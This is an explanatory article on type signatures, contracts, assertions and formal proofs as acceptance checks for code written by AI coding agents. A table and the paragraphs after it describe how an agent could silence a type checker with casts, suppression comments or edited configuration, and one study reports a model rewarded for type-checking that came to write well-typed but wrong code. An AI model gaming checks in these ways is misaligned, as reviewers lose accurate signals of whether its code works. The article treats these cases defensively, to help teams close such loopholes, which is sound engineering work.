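# Executable contracts, type signatures and formal postconditions as acceptance criteria for code written by AI agents

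## Contracts, types and postconditions as a definition of done

An acceptance criterion is a condition that work must meet before the person who requested it treats it as finished. Software teams have traditionally relied on written requirements, tests and code review. AI coding agents are language models that plan, write and test software over many steps with little supervision. They produce code faster than people can read it, so machines have to do part of the checking. The person writes a condition, the agent returns code, and a checking program accepts or rejects it. The condition may be a type signature, which specifies only what kind of data goes in and comes out, an assertion that runs with the code, or a property tested on generated inputs. The most demanding kind is a logical statement about every result the code could return, for which the agent must supply a proof.

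GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, is a current example. A team agrees on what the software should do and signs off on it. An agent then writes the implementation and a proof, which is checked by Verus, a verifier for Rust. Tests cover whatever is hard to prove. Before merging the code, the team reads a short receipt instead of reviewing every line. Researchers study a simpler version of this arrangement called vericoding. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives a model an English description, a function signature and a formal specification. The model returns code and a proof, and the main measure of success is whether the verifier accepts them.

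*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) defines the acceptance set of a specification as all the implementations that a validator passes. Without a written specification, no such set exists, and acceptance comes down to running the program a few times and judging whether the results look right, which is the loose habit that formal checks replace. Some requirements still can't be checked by machine. For these, Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, has the agent write an evidence file containing the inputs it drew on and its rationale. An automatic check can confirm that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate, but nothing mechanically checks the rationale, which is ordinary prose.

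### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

The vocabulary for machine-checkable conditions is much older than AI agents. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare proposed describing a program by two assertions about the values of its variables, one for before it starts and one for after it ends. He credited the treatment largely to Robert Floyd, who had applied it to flowcharts. The caller has to guarantee the first assertion, the precondition P, and the program has to guarantee the second, the postcondition Q. Computer scientists now write the claim that a program C meets this specification as the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before C starts, Q holds when C finishes.

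Hoare's worked example divides x by y, both non-negative integers, by repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0. As long as y ≤ r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. Dividing 7 by 2 takes the pair (r, q) through (7, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), and r + 2q equals 7 every time. The equation x = r + y × q is a loop invariant, a condition that is true before and after every pass of the loop. Since the loop stops only when r < y, the postcondition follows for any number of passes, which is how a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions* (Toth, 2011) defines class invariants, a term from object-oriented programming, as conditions on an object's stored values that hold after its creation and before and after every public call. A contract is the set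 of all preconditions, postconditions and invariants attached to a piece of code.

The precondition in the division example is "true", so it allows y = 0, in which case the loop never ends. The triple still holds because it covers only runs that finish, a limitation Hoare pointed out. Modern tools often check termination too. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) notes that Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepts a method only if it terminates on every input that satisfies the precondition.

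### The outputs that a specification admits

A proof that code meets a postcondition is worth only as much as the postcondition. Silva and colleagues measure this through the admitted outputs. For an input x these are

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)},

the set of all results y that the postcondition would accept. A specification is strong when at least one input satisfies the precondition and A(x) has exactly one member for every such input. It is weak when A(x) has more than one member for some allowed input, and infeasible when A(x) is empty for some allowed input. It is vacuous when no input satisfies the precondition at all. Every program meets a vacuous specification, since no allowed input ever puts the program to the test.

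Whether Hoare's division specification is feasible depends on its precondition. If y is positive, exactly one quotient and remainder fit. If y is 0, no non-negative remainder is smaller than y, so A is empty. The specification is therefore infeasible with the precondition "true" and strong with the precondition y > 0. *Meanings as programs* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) treats a specification as a set (the allowed inputs) plus a relation (the acceptable input-output pairs), and makes a similar point with square roots. The relation "output squared is approximately the input" is infeasible over all real numbers, because negative numbers have no real root. It becomes feasible when restricted to non-negative numbers, but it is still weak, since both 2 and −2 are acceptable outputs for 4.

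Sometimes the person wants a weak specification. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a reading for a programming course, gives the example of a function that finds a value in an array and returns an index where it occurs. If the value occurs twice, either index is acceptable, and the caller may not care which one comes back. The course calls such specifications underdetermined, to avoid suggesting that the program behaves randomly, since a deterministic program can satisfy one. A weak specification becomes a problem when the person does care which answer comes back but leaves out the clause that specifies it.

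### Sorting three numbers

Sorting is the standard example of a postcondition with a missing clause. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (Marron, 2026) describes it as a common mistake to require that the output be sorted but forget to require that it be a permutation of the input, with the same elements, each as often as before. To measure the effect of this mistake, take the input [3,1,2] and consider as candidate outputs all lists of length at most 3 over the numbers 1, 2 and 3. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 candidates, counting the empty list.

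| Postcondition | Admitted outputs for [3,1,2] | Some of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | [], [2,1], [3,1,2] |
| Sorted | 20 | [], [2], [1,1,3] |
| Sorted, and of length 3 | 10 | [1,1,1], [2,3,3], [1,2,3] |
| Sorted, and a permutation of the input | 1 | [1,2,3] |

The 20 sorted lists comprise one of length 0, three of length 1, six of length 2 and ten of length 3. Requiring the output to be sorted removes only half of the candidates, though it sounds like most of the task. The length clause halves them again, and the permutation clause eliminates all but one of the remaining ten. Capping the length and values makes it possible to count the candidates. Without the caps, "sorted" admits infinitely many outputs, while the last row still admits one.

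A specification can be weak even if it allows only one output for a particular input. Suppose someone replaces the permutation clause with "of the same length, and containing the same set of values". For [3,1,2], the specification still allows only [1,2,3]. For [2,1,2], it allows both the correct output, [1,2,2], and an incorrect one, [1,1,2].

Marron's remedy is to add an example, [3,1,2] giving [1,2,3], to the bare "sorted" postcondition, arguing that one example is enough to convey the intent to a language model. That is plausible, but the example is much weaker as a check because it fixes the output for only one input. For every other input, any sorted list still satisfies the postcondition.

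Zhao and colleagues observe that bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy even the full postcondition, although bubble sort is far slower on long lists. A(x) counts outputs, so it does not reflect the choice of algorithm, the running time or the memory use. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second filter, in which a language model judges whether code that has passed the verifier uses the algorithm named in the task description.

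### Comparing two specifications

"Strong" in the sense above is absolute. There is also a relative sense, which matters when someone edits a specification and needs to know whether the new version demands at least as much of the program as the old one. Specification 1 is at least as strong as specification 2 when

P2 ⇒ P1, and (P2 ∧ Q1) ⇒ Q2.

Toth uses the condition to decide when a subclass can safely replace its parent class, and traces it to Chen and Cheng and to Barbara Liskov. A caller who relies on specification 2 supplies inputs that satisfy P2. By the first implication, those inputs also satisfy P1, so a program that meets specification 1 must satisfy Q1 on them. By the second implication, Q2 then holds on those inputs too. The last three rows of the sorting table form a chain under this order, each at least as strong as the one above it. Other pairs have no order. MIT compares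 "the value occurs at least once; return its lowest index" with "no precondition; return any index of the value, or −1 if it is missing". The second covers more inputs but guarantees less about the ones they share, so neither is stronger.

The second implication needs P2 to exclude inputs that specification 2 does not allow. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Suppose specification 2 allows only non-empty arrays and requires the largest element, while specification 1 allows every array and also requires −1 for the empty one. Specification 1 is stronger, yet its answer for the empty array violates the postcondition of specification 2, because −1 is not an element of the array. Including P2 removes this irrelevant case. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately omits P2 from its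 comparisons so that a failed implication points to a single clause. As a result, some specifications fail the comparison even though they do not differ on any relevant input.

Marron starts with a payment function that has only a type signature (an amount, a payer, a payee) and adds the preconditions that the amount be above zero and at most 100 dollars. These make the function safer for an agent to call, but they also weaken the specification for whoever implements it, because the implementer has fewer inputs to handle. The caller is responsible for meeting the preconditions, while the implementer only has to meet the postconditions when they hold. If an agent's task is to write the code, each extra precondition therefore makes the task easier, up to the point where no input satisfies the preconditions and any code meets the specification.

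### Soundness, completeness and intent

The person who set the task also needs to know whether the specification matches what they meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) divides this question in two. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Suppose the task is to sort [3,1,2] in ascending order. The specification "sorted" is sound because it accepts [1,2,3], but badly incomplete because it also accepts 19 of the other 39 candidates. "Sorted from largest to smallest, and a permutation of the input" accepts only [3,2,1]. It is a strong specification of the wrong task, and it is unsound because it rejects [1,2,3].

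A postcondition can easily accept all correct results or reject all wrong ones if it doesn't have to do both. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores postconditions on both. The postcondition "true" accepts anything, so it gets 1.0 for accepting correct results and 0.0 for rejecting wrong ones. A postcondition of "false" would get the reverse scores.

The two words have no settled meaning in this literature, so readers should check the definitions each time. Lahiri, Huang and colleagues, and *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) use them as above, while Wang and colleagues and *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code in Lean, swap them. As a result, nearly the same bug, a contract that doesn't require the result to come from the input, has been given both names. Huang and colleagues call it incompleteness when they discuss a contract for the largest element that requires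 only a result no smaller than any element, so that 100 passes for [3,1,4,1,5]. Wang and colleagues call it unsoundness when they discuss a contract for the shortest list in a collection that constrains only the length of the result, so that [9] passes when the collection holds [1,2] and [3].

When a task has a single right answer for each input, a specification that is strong in the absolute sense admits only one answer, so if it accepts the right one, it must reject all the others. A strong specification that is sound is therefore also complete. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* relies on the same logic when it tests a specification on known cases, checking first whether the specification accepts the expected output and then whether it accepts any other.

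No verifier can settle soundness. A verifier takes code, a specification and a proof, and establishes that the specification allows everything the code does, but it has no access to what the user had in mind. Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and that proof can help only if someone can describe those intentions rigorously. According to Lahiri, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Wang and colleagues get around this in their evaluation by comparing each generated contract with a reference contract, so their results depend on whether the reference is right.

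### Which inputs each kind of check covers

The available checks differ in which inputs they cover. A compiler checks a type signature before the program runs and for every input, though it usually checks only the form of the data. A run-time assertion can state the full postcondition, but it covers only the inputs the program meets in use; as Lahiri notes, it catches an error only when something triggers it. Generated tests evaluate the same condition in advance, on as many inputs as the generator produces. A proof in Dafny, Verus or Lean covers every input that satisfies the precondition. How many inputs a check covers is separate from how many outputs it allows for each one. A proof of "sorted" covers every list but allows 20 candidate outputs for [3,1,2], while a run-time assertion of "sorted and a permutation" allows only one but checks only the lists the program receives.

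## What a type signature requires of a program

A type is a set of values, such as the integers or the lists of integers, and a function's type signature names the type of each input and of the result. Before a program runs, a type checker, usually part of the compiler, works out the type of every expression from the program's text and rejects the program if an expression has the wrong type for its place. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a TypeScript example in which the variable `num` holds a number and the function `parseInt` takes a string. The checker rejects `parseInt(num, 10)` and accepts `parseInt(num.toString())`. It doesn't need the value of `num` to decide this, so the result holds for every input. The checker also rejects some programs that would have worked. In this example, JavaScript, the language TypeScript compiles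 to, would have converted the number to a string and run the rejected call.

*LACUNA* (2026) uses a type as the acceptance check for an agent's code. Where a Scala program needs a value of some type T, the programmer writes a call to an agent with a task description. The model receives the task, the type and the surrounding code, and returns Scala source, which the compiler checks against T. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. The more precisely T describes the required value, the more incorrect code the check can reject.

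### From a list of integers to a full postcondition

The obvious signature for sorting is `List Int → List Int`. It allows all 40 candidate outputs for [3,1,2] counted earlier, because each is a list of integers. A program that always returns the empty list also satisfies it. The signature rules out only results of the wrong type, such as text or a single number.

Programmers can catch more mistakes with an ordinary type system by defining more types. If a payment function takes the payer and the payee as two strings, an agent can swap them and the code still compiles. With separate `Payer` and `Payee` types, the swap is a compile error. Separate types can also prevent code from confusing dollars with cents, or customer numbers with order numbers. Similarly, a programmer can define a `SortedList` type that only one module can create. If a search routine that needs sorted input takes a `SortedList`,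 no caller can pass it anything else by mistake. The compiler doesn't check that the module really sorts, so someone still has to review or test it.

A sum type goes further by listing the alternative forms a value can take, each with its own data. An order record with a "paid" flag, a "refunded" flag and an optional payment date has eight possible combinations, of which only three make sense: unpaid without a date, paid with a date, and refunded with a date. A sum type with exactly those three alternatives makes the other five impossible to write, which programmers call making invalid states unrepresentable. The earlier method that returned −1 as the largest element of an empty array has a similar problem, because −1 can also be the largest element of a non-empty array. An optional integer, either "none" or "some n", separates the two cases. Sorting gains very little from a type of non-empty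 lists, which excludes only the empty list from the results and leaves 39 candidates.

A refinement type attaches a logical condition to an existing type, as in `{v : Int | v > 0}` for the positive integers. Liquid Haskell adds such types to Haskell, and the language F* has them built in. Both translate the conditions into formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for proofs automatically. Liquid Haskell restricts the conditions to a logic that the solver can usually handle alone, while F* allows richer conditions and sometimes needs help from the programmer. In either, a programmer can define a list type in which no element exceeds a later one, and can also require a function's result to be as long as its input.

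In a dependently typed language, a type can mention the values of the program. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, names Lean and Agda as examples. The signature for sorting in Lean can read:

`def sort (xs : List Int) : {ys : List Int // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs}`

The type of the result depends on the input `xs`. A value of this type is a list `ys` together with a proof that each element is at most every later one and that `ys` is a permutation of `xs`. An agent can't return the empty list for [3,1,2] because there is no proof that the empty list is a permutation of [3,1,2]. The signature now contains the full postcondition, so checking the type includes checking the proof.

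| Result type for sorting | Admitted outputs for [3,1,2] | A trivial program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| List of integers | 40 | Always return [] |
| Non-empty list of integers | 39 | Always return [1] |
| Refinement: ascending | 20 | Always return [] |
| Refinement: ascending, same length as the input | 10 | Return a 1 for each input element |
| Dependent type: ascending permutation of the input | 1 | None |

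The non-empty row applies only to non-empty inputs. The last row still depends on the author remembering to include both clauses. Without `ys.Perm xs`, the Lean signature again allows 20 outputs, and the proof becomes much easier to write.

### What a type alone can settle

Some types allow very few programs even without logical conditions. A function from `Bool` to `Bool` has two possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are 2² = 4 total functions (functions that return a result for every input). They are the identity, negation, "always true" and "always false".

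Types with a variable in them can allow even fewer programs. A function of type "for all a, a → a" has to work for every type a, and the only total function that does so returns its input. Milewski (2014), in *parametricity money for nothing and theorems for free*, explains intuitively that a function of type "for all a, List a → List a" can only rearrange, repeat or drop the elements it receives, because it has no way to alter them or make new ones. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed how to derive such facts from the type alone, using a theorem by John Reynolds.

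Let r be a function of type "for all a, List a → List a". Take any relation between the values of two types, and call two lists related if they have the same length and their elements are related position by position. Reynolds's theorem implies that r turns related lists into related lists. Now choose a function f and let x be related to y when y = f(x). The theorem becomes

r(map f xs) = map f (r(xs)),

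where "map f" applies f to each element of a list. Changing the elements first and then applying r gives the same result as doing it the other way round.

To see what r can do to a list xs = [x₀, …, xₙ₋₁], consider the type whose only values are the positions 0 to n−1, and let f(i) = xᵢ. Then xs is map f [0, …, n−1], so the equation gives

r(xs) = map f (r([0, …, n−1])).

The list r([0, …, n−1]) can contain only positions, because its element type has no other values. Every element of r(xs) is therefore one of the xᵢ. The positions can appear in any order, more than once or not at all, as Milewski lists. The same argument, using a type with a single value ∗, shows that a function r of type "a → a" returns its argument. If f(∗) = x, then r(x) = f(r(∗)) = f(∗) = x.

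The derivation also shows that the positions r picks depend only on the length n, since the elements of xs appear nowhere in r([0, …, n−1]). A function of this type therefore cannot sort. If r turns [3,1,2] into [1,2,3], it picks positions 1, 2 and 0, so it must turn [1,2,3] into [2,3,1].

For the 27 lists of length 3 over the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with outputs limited to the 40 candidates, the signature `List Int → List Int` permits 40²⁷, or about 1.8 × 10⁴³, different functions, because each input can map to any of the 40 outputs. The version with a type variable permits only 40 functions, and none of them sorts all 27 lists. Passing the comparison in as an argument gives the type "for all a, (a → a → Bool) → List a → List a", which a sorting function can have. A function of this type still can't return elements that weren't in the input, but one that returns the empty list or the unsorted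 input also passes the type check.

This assumes that the code can't look inside the elements. The Cambridge course notes *Parametricity* call a function parametric when it behaves uniformly at every type. Many popular languages don't enforce that. JavaScript's built-in `sort` method accepts arrays of any element type and compares the elements as text by default. A TypeScript function declared to take and return `T[]` for any `T` can therefore call `sort` and turn [3,1,2] into [1,2,3].

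### Compiling more often and doing the task more often

GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) calls types a "shared contract" between developers, frameworks and AI tools, and argues that they matter more as people write less of their code themselves. Type checking might make models' code compile more often, and it might also make the code do its task more often, as judged by tests. The evidence for the first effect is much better.

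Mündler and colleagues enforced type rules while a language model generated code. Each time the model adds a token (a short piece of text), their software checks whether the unfinished program can still be completed as a well-typed one. If it can't, the model has to pick another token. Half-written expressions are hard to judge because their type can still change. For example, `num` is not a string, but it can be continued as `num.toString()`, which is. The software therefore searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required one. Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises.

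About 94% of the compile errors were type errors, so enforcing only the grammar would have helped little. On new programs, grammar constraints would have removed at most 9.0% of the compile errors on HumanEval and 4.8% on MBPP, while type constraints removed 74.8% and 56.0%. With type constraints, the number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average, and generation took 39% to 52% longer.

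Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same method on the same six models and got the opposite result, with the models nearly always passing more tests without constraints. They also trained two of the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passed the method's type checker. The table gives HumanEval results for those two models, one weak and one strong.

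| Change | Model | Programs that compile | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on failed programs only (Mündler and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 83.8% → 93.1% | 29.1% → 30.2% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 97.3% → 99.7% | 79.6% → 81.8% |
| Constraints on every program (Biagiola and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% → 90.7% | 35.7% → 32.0% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% → 90.9% | 82.3% → 72.3% |
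| Reward for passing the type checker (Biagiola and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% → 97.9% | 35.7% → 32.8% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% → 98.6% | 82.3% → 82.0% |

The first two rows come from 636 programs per model. For Gemma, 59 more programs compiled, but only about 7 more passed. For Qwen, 15 more compiled and about 14 more passed. This suggests that when a strong model's code fails to compile, the type error is often its only fault, whereas a weak model's code tends to have other faults too.

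The two teams probably disagree because they applied the constraints differently. Mündler and colleagues regenerated only programs that had already failed to compile, so the constraints could not break one that compiled. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program, using software that supports only part of TypeScript. In one case, a model began a call to `isPalindrome`, a helper function it would have defined later in the program. TypeScript allows a call to a function defined further down, but the constraint software doesn't. The model had already written "is", so it completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers.

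The last pair of rows is the most relevant to using types as an acceptance criterion. After training, Gemma wrote more code that compiled but less that worked. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favours well-typed but incorrect programs. The stronger model hardly changed, so the result does not establish a general rule.

Coding agents more commonly run the compiler on finished code and read the errors. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models up to five attempts at each of 699 tasks in C, showing them the compiler's messages between attempts. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The programs' similarity to reference solutions, which the study used to judge their content, stayed about the same. The study did not run tests, so it doesn't show whether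 more of the programs were correct. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark that did, found that feedback raised the share of programs that passed by 5 points on average. The models easily fixed missing imports and simple type mismatches but had much more trouble with faulty algorithms. The description of *openJiuwen* (2026), a coding agent that receives type errors after each relevant edit, notes that this feedback does not by itself establish that the business logic is correct or that the task is done.

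For larger repairs in existing software, Pyrefly's *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from about 80% to 84% when they had a Python type checker, but only in code that already had plenty of type annotations. In sparsely annotated code, the checker had no meaningful effect, and agents sometimes got sidetracked fixing type errors in neighbouring code. A four-point gain is weak evidence, particularly as the talk doesn't give the number of tasks. The tasks in heavily and sparsely annotated code also used different type checkers and models, so the annotations may not explain the contrast. When the checker ran only once, at the end, the models never went back to fix anything.

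Comparisons between whole languages are even less conclusive. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh had Claude Opus 4.6 build a miniature version of the version-control tool Git in March 2026. Ruby, Python and JavaScript, which don't check types before running, were cheapest at $0.36 to $0.39 per attempt, against $0.62 for TypeScript. Python took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long when the code had to be fully annotated and pass a strict type checker. Only 3 of the 600 runs failed their tests, all of them in Rust or Haskell, which have strict type systems. But the engineer Dan Luu found that the Rust failures came from a test that looked for the program in the wrong place, and that another check passed whatever value it found. Endoh's experiment therefore provides some evidence about the cost of small tasks but very little about correctness.

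Luu then had GPT-5.6 Sol write two larger programs, a decoder for the zstd compression format and a version of the document converter Pandoc. Hidden tests showed no clear advantage for languages with or without static type checking.

### Ways around the type checker

An agent can also get rid of type errors without making a function return what its signature declares. Most languages let a programmer override the type checker, and even a well-typed function can fail to return. Each row below shows how a function declared to return a list of integers can compile but never produce one.

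| Way around | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| `any` in TypeScript | `return JSON.parse(text)`, whose result has type `any` | The `strict` setting, with the lint rules `no-explicit-any` and `no-unsafe-return` |
| Cast | `return "done" as unknown as number[]` | The lint rule `consistent-type-assertions`, set to `never` |
| Suppression comment | `// @ts-ignore` above the faulty line | The lint rule `ban-ts-comment`, with no exceptions |
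| Unsafe block in Rust | Reinterpreting other data as a list with `transmute` | `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` |
| Exception | `throw new Error()`, or `panic!()` in Rust | A sum type for success or failure, with lint rules against throwing |
| Non-termination | `while (true) {}` | A language that checks termination, such as Lean or F* |

TypeScript's `any` switches off checking for a value, so code can use it as a string, a list or anything else. The `strict` setting forbids `any` only where the compiler would silently infer it, so a team needs a lint rule, enforced by a separate style checker, to catch an `any` that the agent writes out. Agents use `any` more often than human programmers do in TypeScript projects, so the rule matters more for them. If `xs` is an array of three numbers, `strict` still gives `xs[5]` the type `number` unless the team also turns on `noUncheckedIndexedAccess`.

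Banning every override isn't always practical in old code. The type checker can give a clean report whether the agent fixed the errors or suppressed them, so the team should count the suppression comments and ask for a reason for each new one. *AgenticTyper* (2026), a project that uses an agent to add types to legacy software, includes a plan to check the annotations by manual review as well as with the type checker. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), a study of bugs in 16 TypeScript projects, lists the cast `as any` among its examples of type errors.

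Rust's `forbid` can bar unsafe code from the agent's own package but not from its dependencies. Exceptions are harder to rule out, because TypeScript signatures don't record them and a library call may throw even if the agent's own code never does. A sum type at least puts the expected failures in the signature. No checker can correctly decide whether every program terminates. Lean and F* therefore require a proof that each recursive call works on something smaller, and reject functions that lack one, including some that would terminate. In languages without such a check, the result for "a → a" needs a qualification, since a function that loops forever also has that type.

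An agent with write access to the whole project can bypass these settings by turning off `strict`, deleting a lint rule or adding a comment that disables a rule for one line. The final check should therefore use configuration files that the agent cannot change, and run the style checker ESLint with `--no-inline-config` so that it ignores such comments.

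## Contract assertions checked while the program runs

An assertion is a true-or-false expression that the program evaluates on its actual values as it runs, raising an error if the expression is false. It can require a result to be sorted and to contain the right elements, which a type signature can't do in most languages. Assertions work in any mainstream language, and a team can leave them on after release to check the agent's code on inputs that its tests never covered.

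### Design by contract

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Bertrand Meyer (1992) turned assertions into a method of dividing responsibility between a function and its callers, which he built into his programming language, Eiffel. He compares a function call to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer has to hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier has to deliver it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier does not have to deliver it. In Eiffel, the precondition goes in a `require` clause, the postcondition in an `ensure` clause, and the conditions on every object of a class in an `invariant` clause. Leaving out a `require` or `ensure` clause has the same effect as including one whose condition is `true`. A postcondition can also use the word `old` to refer to a value from before the call, as in `balance = old balance + sum`.

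A false precondition indicates a bug in the caller, while a false postcondition or invariant indicates a bug in the function. If an agent wrote only the caller or only the function, the error message shows whose code needs fixing, provided the contract is correct.

Meyer opposes defensive programming, which checks the same condition in both the caller and the function. The extra code can have bugs of its own, so he wants each condition either in the `require` clause or in an `if` in the body, but not both. The online Eiffel tutorial, *ET*, reserves contracts for calls between parts of the software. User input needs an ordinary `if`, since a user's typo is not a bug in the software.

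### One call from entry to exit

The tutorial's main example is a bank account with a `deposit` function. Suppose the account has a balance of 100 from two deposits, all checks are on, and another part of the program calls `deposit(50)`.

1. On entry, the program evaluates the precondition, 50 ≥ 0, and the class invariant, which requires the balance to equal the total of the stored list of deposits. Both are 100.
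2. It saves the values that the postcondition needs: a balance of 100 and a count of 2.
3. It runs the body.
4. On exit, it checks that the count has risen by 1 and the balance by 50, then evaluates the invariant again.

Suppose an agent wrote the body and forgot to add the new deposit to the list. The count is 3 and the balance is 150, so the postcondition holds. But the list still adds up to 100, so the invariant fails. Eiffel raises an exception labeled with the failed clause, `consistent_balance`. Unless some code handles it, the program prints a trace and stops. The fault here is in `deposit`, but if the caller had passed −50, the clause `non_negative` would have failed before the body ran, and the fault would have been the caller's.

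A team can choose how much Eiffel checks in each class, from nothing to every assertion. The default is preconditions only. Meyer reasons that a released library has probably had most of its bugs fixed, while the program that calls it is still new and may pass it bad arguments. An agent, however, often writes a new function for callers that are old and tested. The default would miss the forgotten list entry, so a team that uses contracts to accept an agent's work has to turn on postconditions and invariants as well.

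An agent also cannot weaken an inherited Eiffel contract by writing a subclass. Eiffel joins any new precondition to the inherited one with "or", and any new postcondition to the inherited one with "and". The subclass's specification is therefore at least as strong as the parent's, in the sense defined earlier.

### The sorting contract and its running cost

In Python, a short wrapper can check the full postcondition for sorting:

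```python
from collections import Counter

def checked_sort(xs):
    old = list(xs)
    ys = agent_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(old)
    return ys
```

The first assertion compares each element with the next. The second compares how often each value occurs in the output and in the original input. Together they accept only the output [1,2,3] for the input [3,1,2], as the dependent type did.

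The second assertion needs the copy in `old` because the agent's function might change `xs`. If the function emptied `xs` and returned an empty list, an assertion that used `xs` would compare two empty lists and pass. The check `all(ys.count(x) == old.count(x) for x in old)` looks equivalent to the second assertion, but it accepts [0,1,2,3] as the output for [3,1,2] because it never counts a value that occurs only in the output.

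For a list of n elements, the wrapper makes up to n − 1 comparisons and counts 2n elements, whereas sorting by comparison typically takes around n log₂ n comparisons. With a million elements, the wrapper makes about 1 million comparisons and 2 million counting steps, while the sort makes roughly 20 million comparisons. The check also needs memory for two copies of the list and two tables of counts. The version with `count` scans both lists again for every element, which takes about 2 trillion steps for a million elements.

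Checking a contract sometimes takes far more computation than running the function itself. Binary search finds a value among a million sorted elements in about 20 steps, but checking its precondition, that the list is sorted, takes 999,999 comparisons. The `SortedList` type described earlier avoids most of this checking, because only the module that creates such lists has to do it.

### Current tools for Python, Java and C++

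The Python library icontract provides Eiffel's clauses as annotations above a function. When a contract fails, the error message contains the condition and the values involved. In an example from icontract's *Usage* page, the result has to exceed x, and the message gives the result as 5 and x as 10. This gives an agent a concrete failing case to work from. To build the message, icontract evaluates the condition a second time, so a condition must not change any data. Developers can mark contracts that are too slow for production as `SLOW`, so that they are checked only on request. The library is still maintained, and *icontract 2.7.3* (Ristin, 2026) lists the January release as stable. Java has a separate contract language, JML, with a syntax close to Java's own.

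C++26, the coming version of the C++ standard, adds preconditions, postconditions and assertions to the language. InfoQ (2026) lists four ways to treat a violation. With "ignore", the program skips the check. With "observe", it calls a handler, which can log the failure, and then continues. With "enforce", it calls the handler and then stops, and with "quick enforce" it stops at once. Whoever builds the program can choose among these without changing the source code.

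Critics wanted checks that nobody could turn off. In *C++26 Contract Assertions, Reasserted*, Doumler, Berne and colleagues (2025) replied that programmers would then leave contracts out of performance-critical code. They conceded that a program can lose a check by accident. If several files contain the same function and the team compiles them with different settings, the final program may keep the unchecked copy.

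Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that C++26 failed its first international approval ballot, mostly because of the dispute over contracts. In November 2026 the committee voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to send the standard out for another ballot with contracts still included. It also added an `enforced` label, which makes the program stop at a violated contract regardless of the build settings. That helps when an agent controls the build files, though an agent that can edit the source can still delete the label. According to wrocpp (2026), GCC supports contracts, Clang has them only in an experimental version, and Microsoft's compiler doesn't have them yet.

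### Postconditions written by language models

Few developers write formal contracts, but a language model can draft one from a function's description. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat. The scores are mainly of historical interest because these models are now several generations old, but later studies have kept much of the method.

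The first benchmark, EvalPlus, has 164 short Python problems, each with a reference solution and, on average, 775 tests. A postcondition counted as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test, which approximates soundness. To measure completeness, Endres and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write faulty solutions (a median of 55 distinct ones per problem) and calculated the share that each correct postcondition rejected.

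When GPT-4 was asked to capture the whole behaviour, 63% of its postconditions were correct, and these rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When it was asked for only one aspect, 77% were correct, but these rejected only 52%. A model can therefore raise its soundness score by writing postconditions that specify less. Among 900 one-aspect postconditions classified by hand, nearly half checked the result's type. Postconditions with type checks rejected 27% of the faulty programs on average, while those with an equation for a numerical part of the result rejected 89%.

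One of their examples is a function that removes duplicates from a list. For [1,2,3,2,4], the description could mean [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4]. GPT-4 produced a postcondition for the second reading, that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. This settles the ambiguity, but an empty list also satisfies the postcondition. Lahiri uses the same example with a second assertion, that every number occurring once in the input must appear in the result. The empty list then fails, but [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] still pass, since neither assertion checks order or repetition in the result.

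Endres and colleagues also used 525 bugs that suited their set-up from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. They generated 40 postconditions for each affected function, ten from each combination of two models and two prompts. A postcondition caught a bug if it passed every test on the repaired code and failed at least one on the faulty code. For example, the documentation for a text formatter in the Apache Commons CLI library gave a maximum line width, but the code sometimes exceeded it. GPT-4 turned this limit into an assertion that no line is longer than the maximum width, and the assertion failed on the faulty code.

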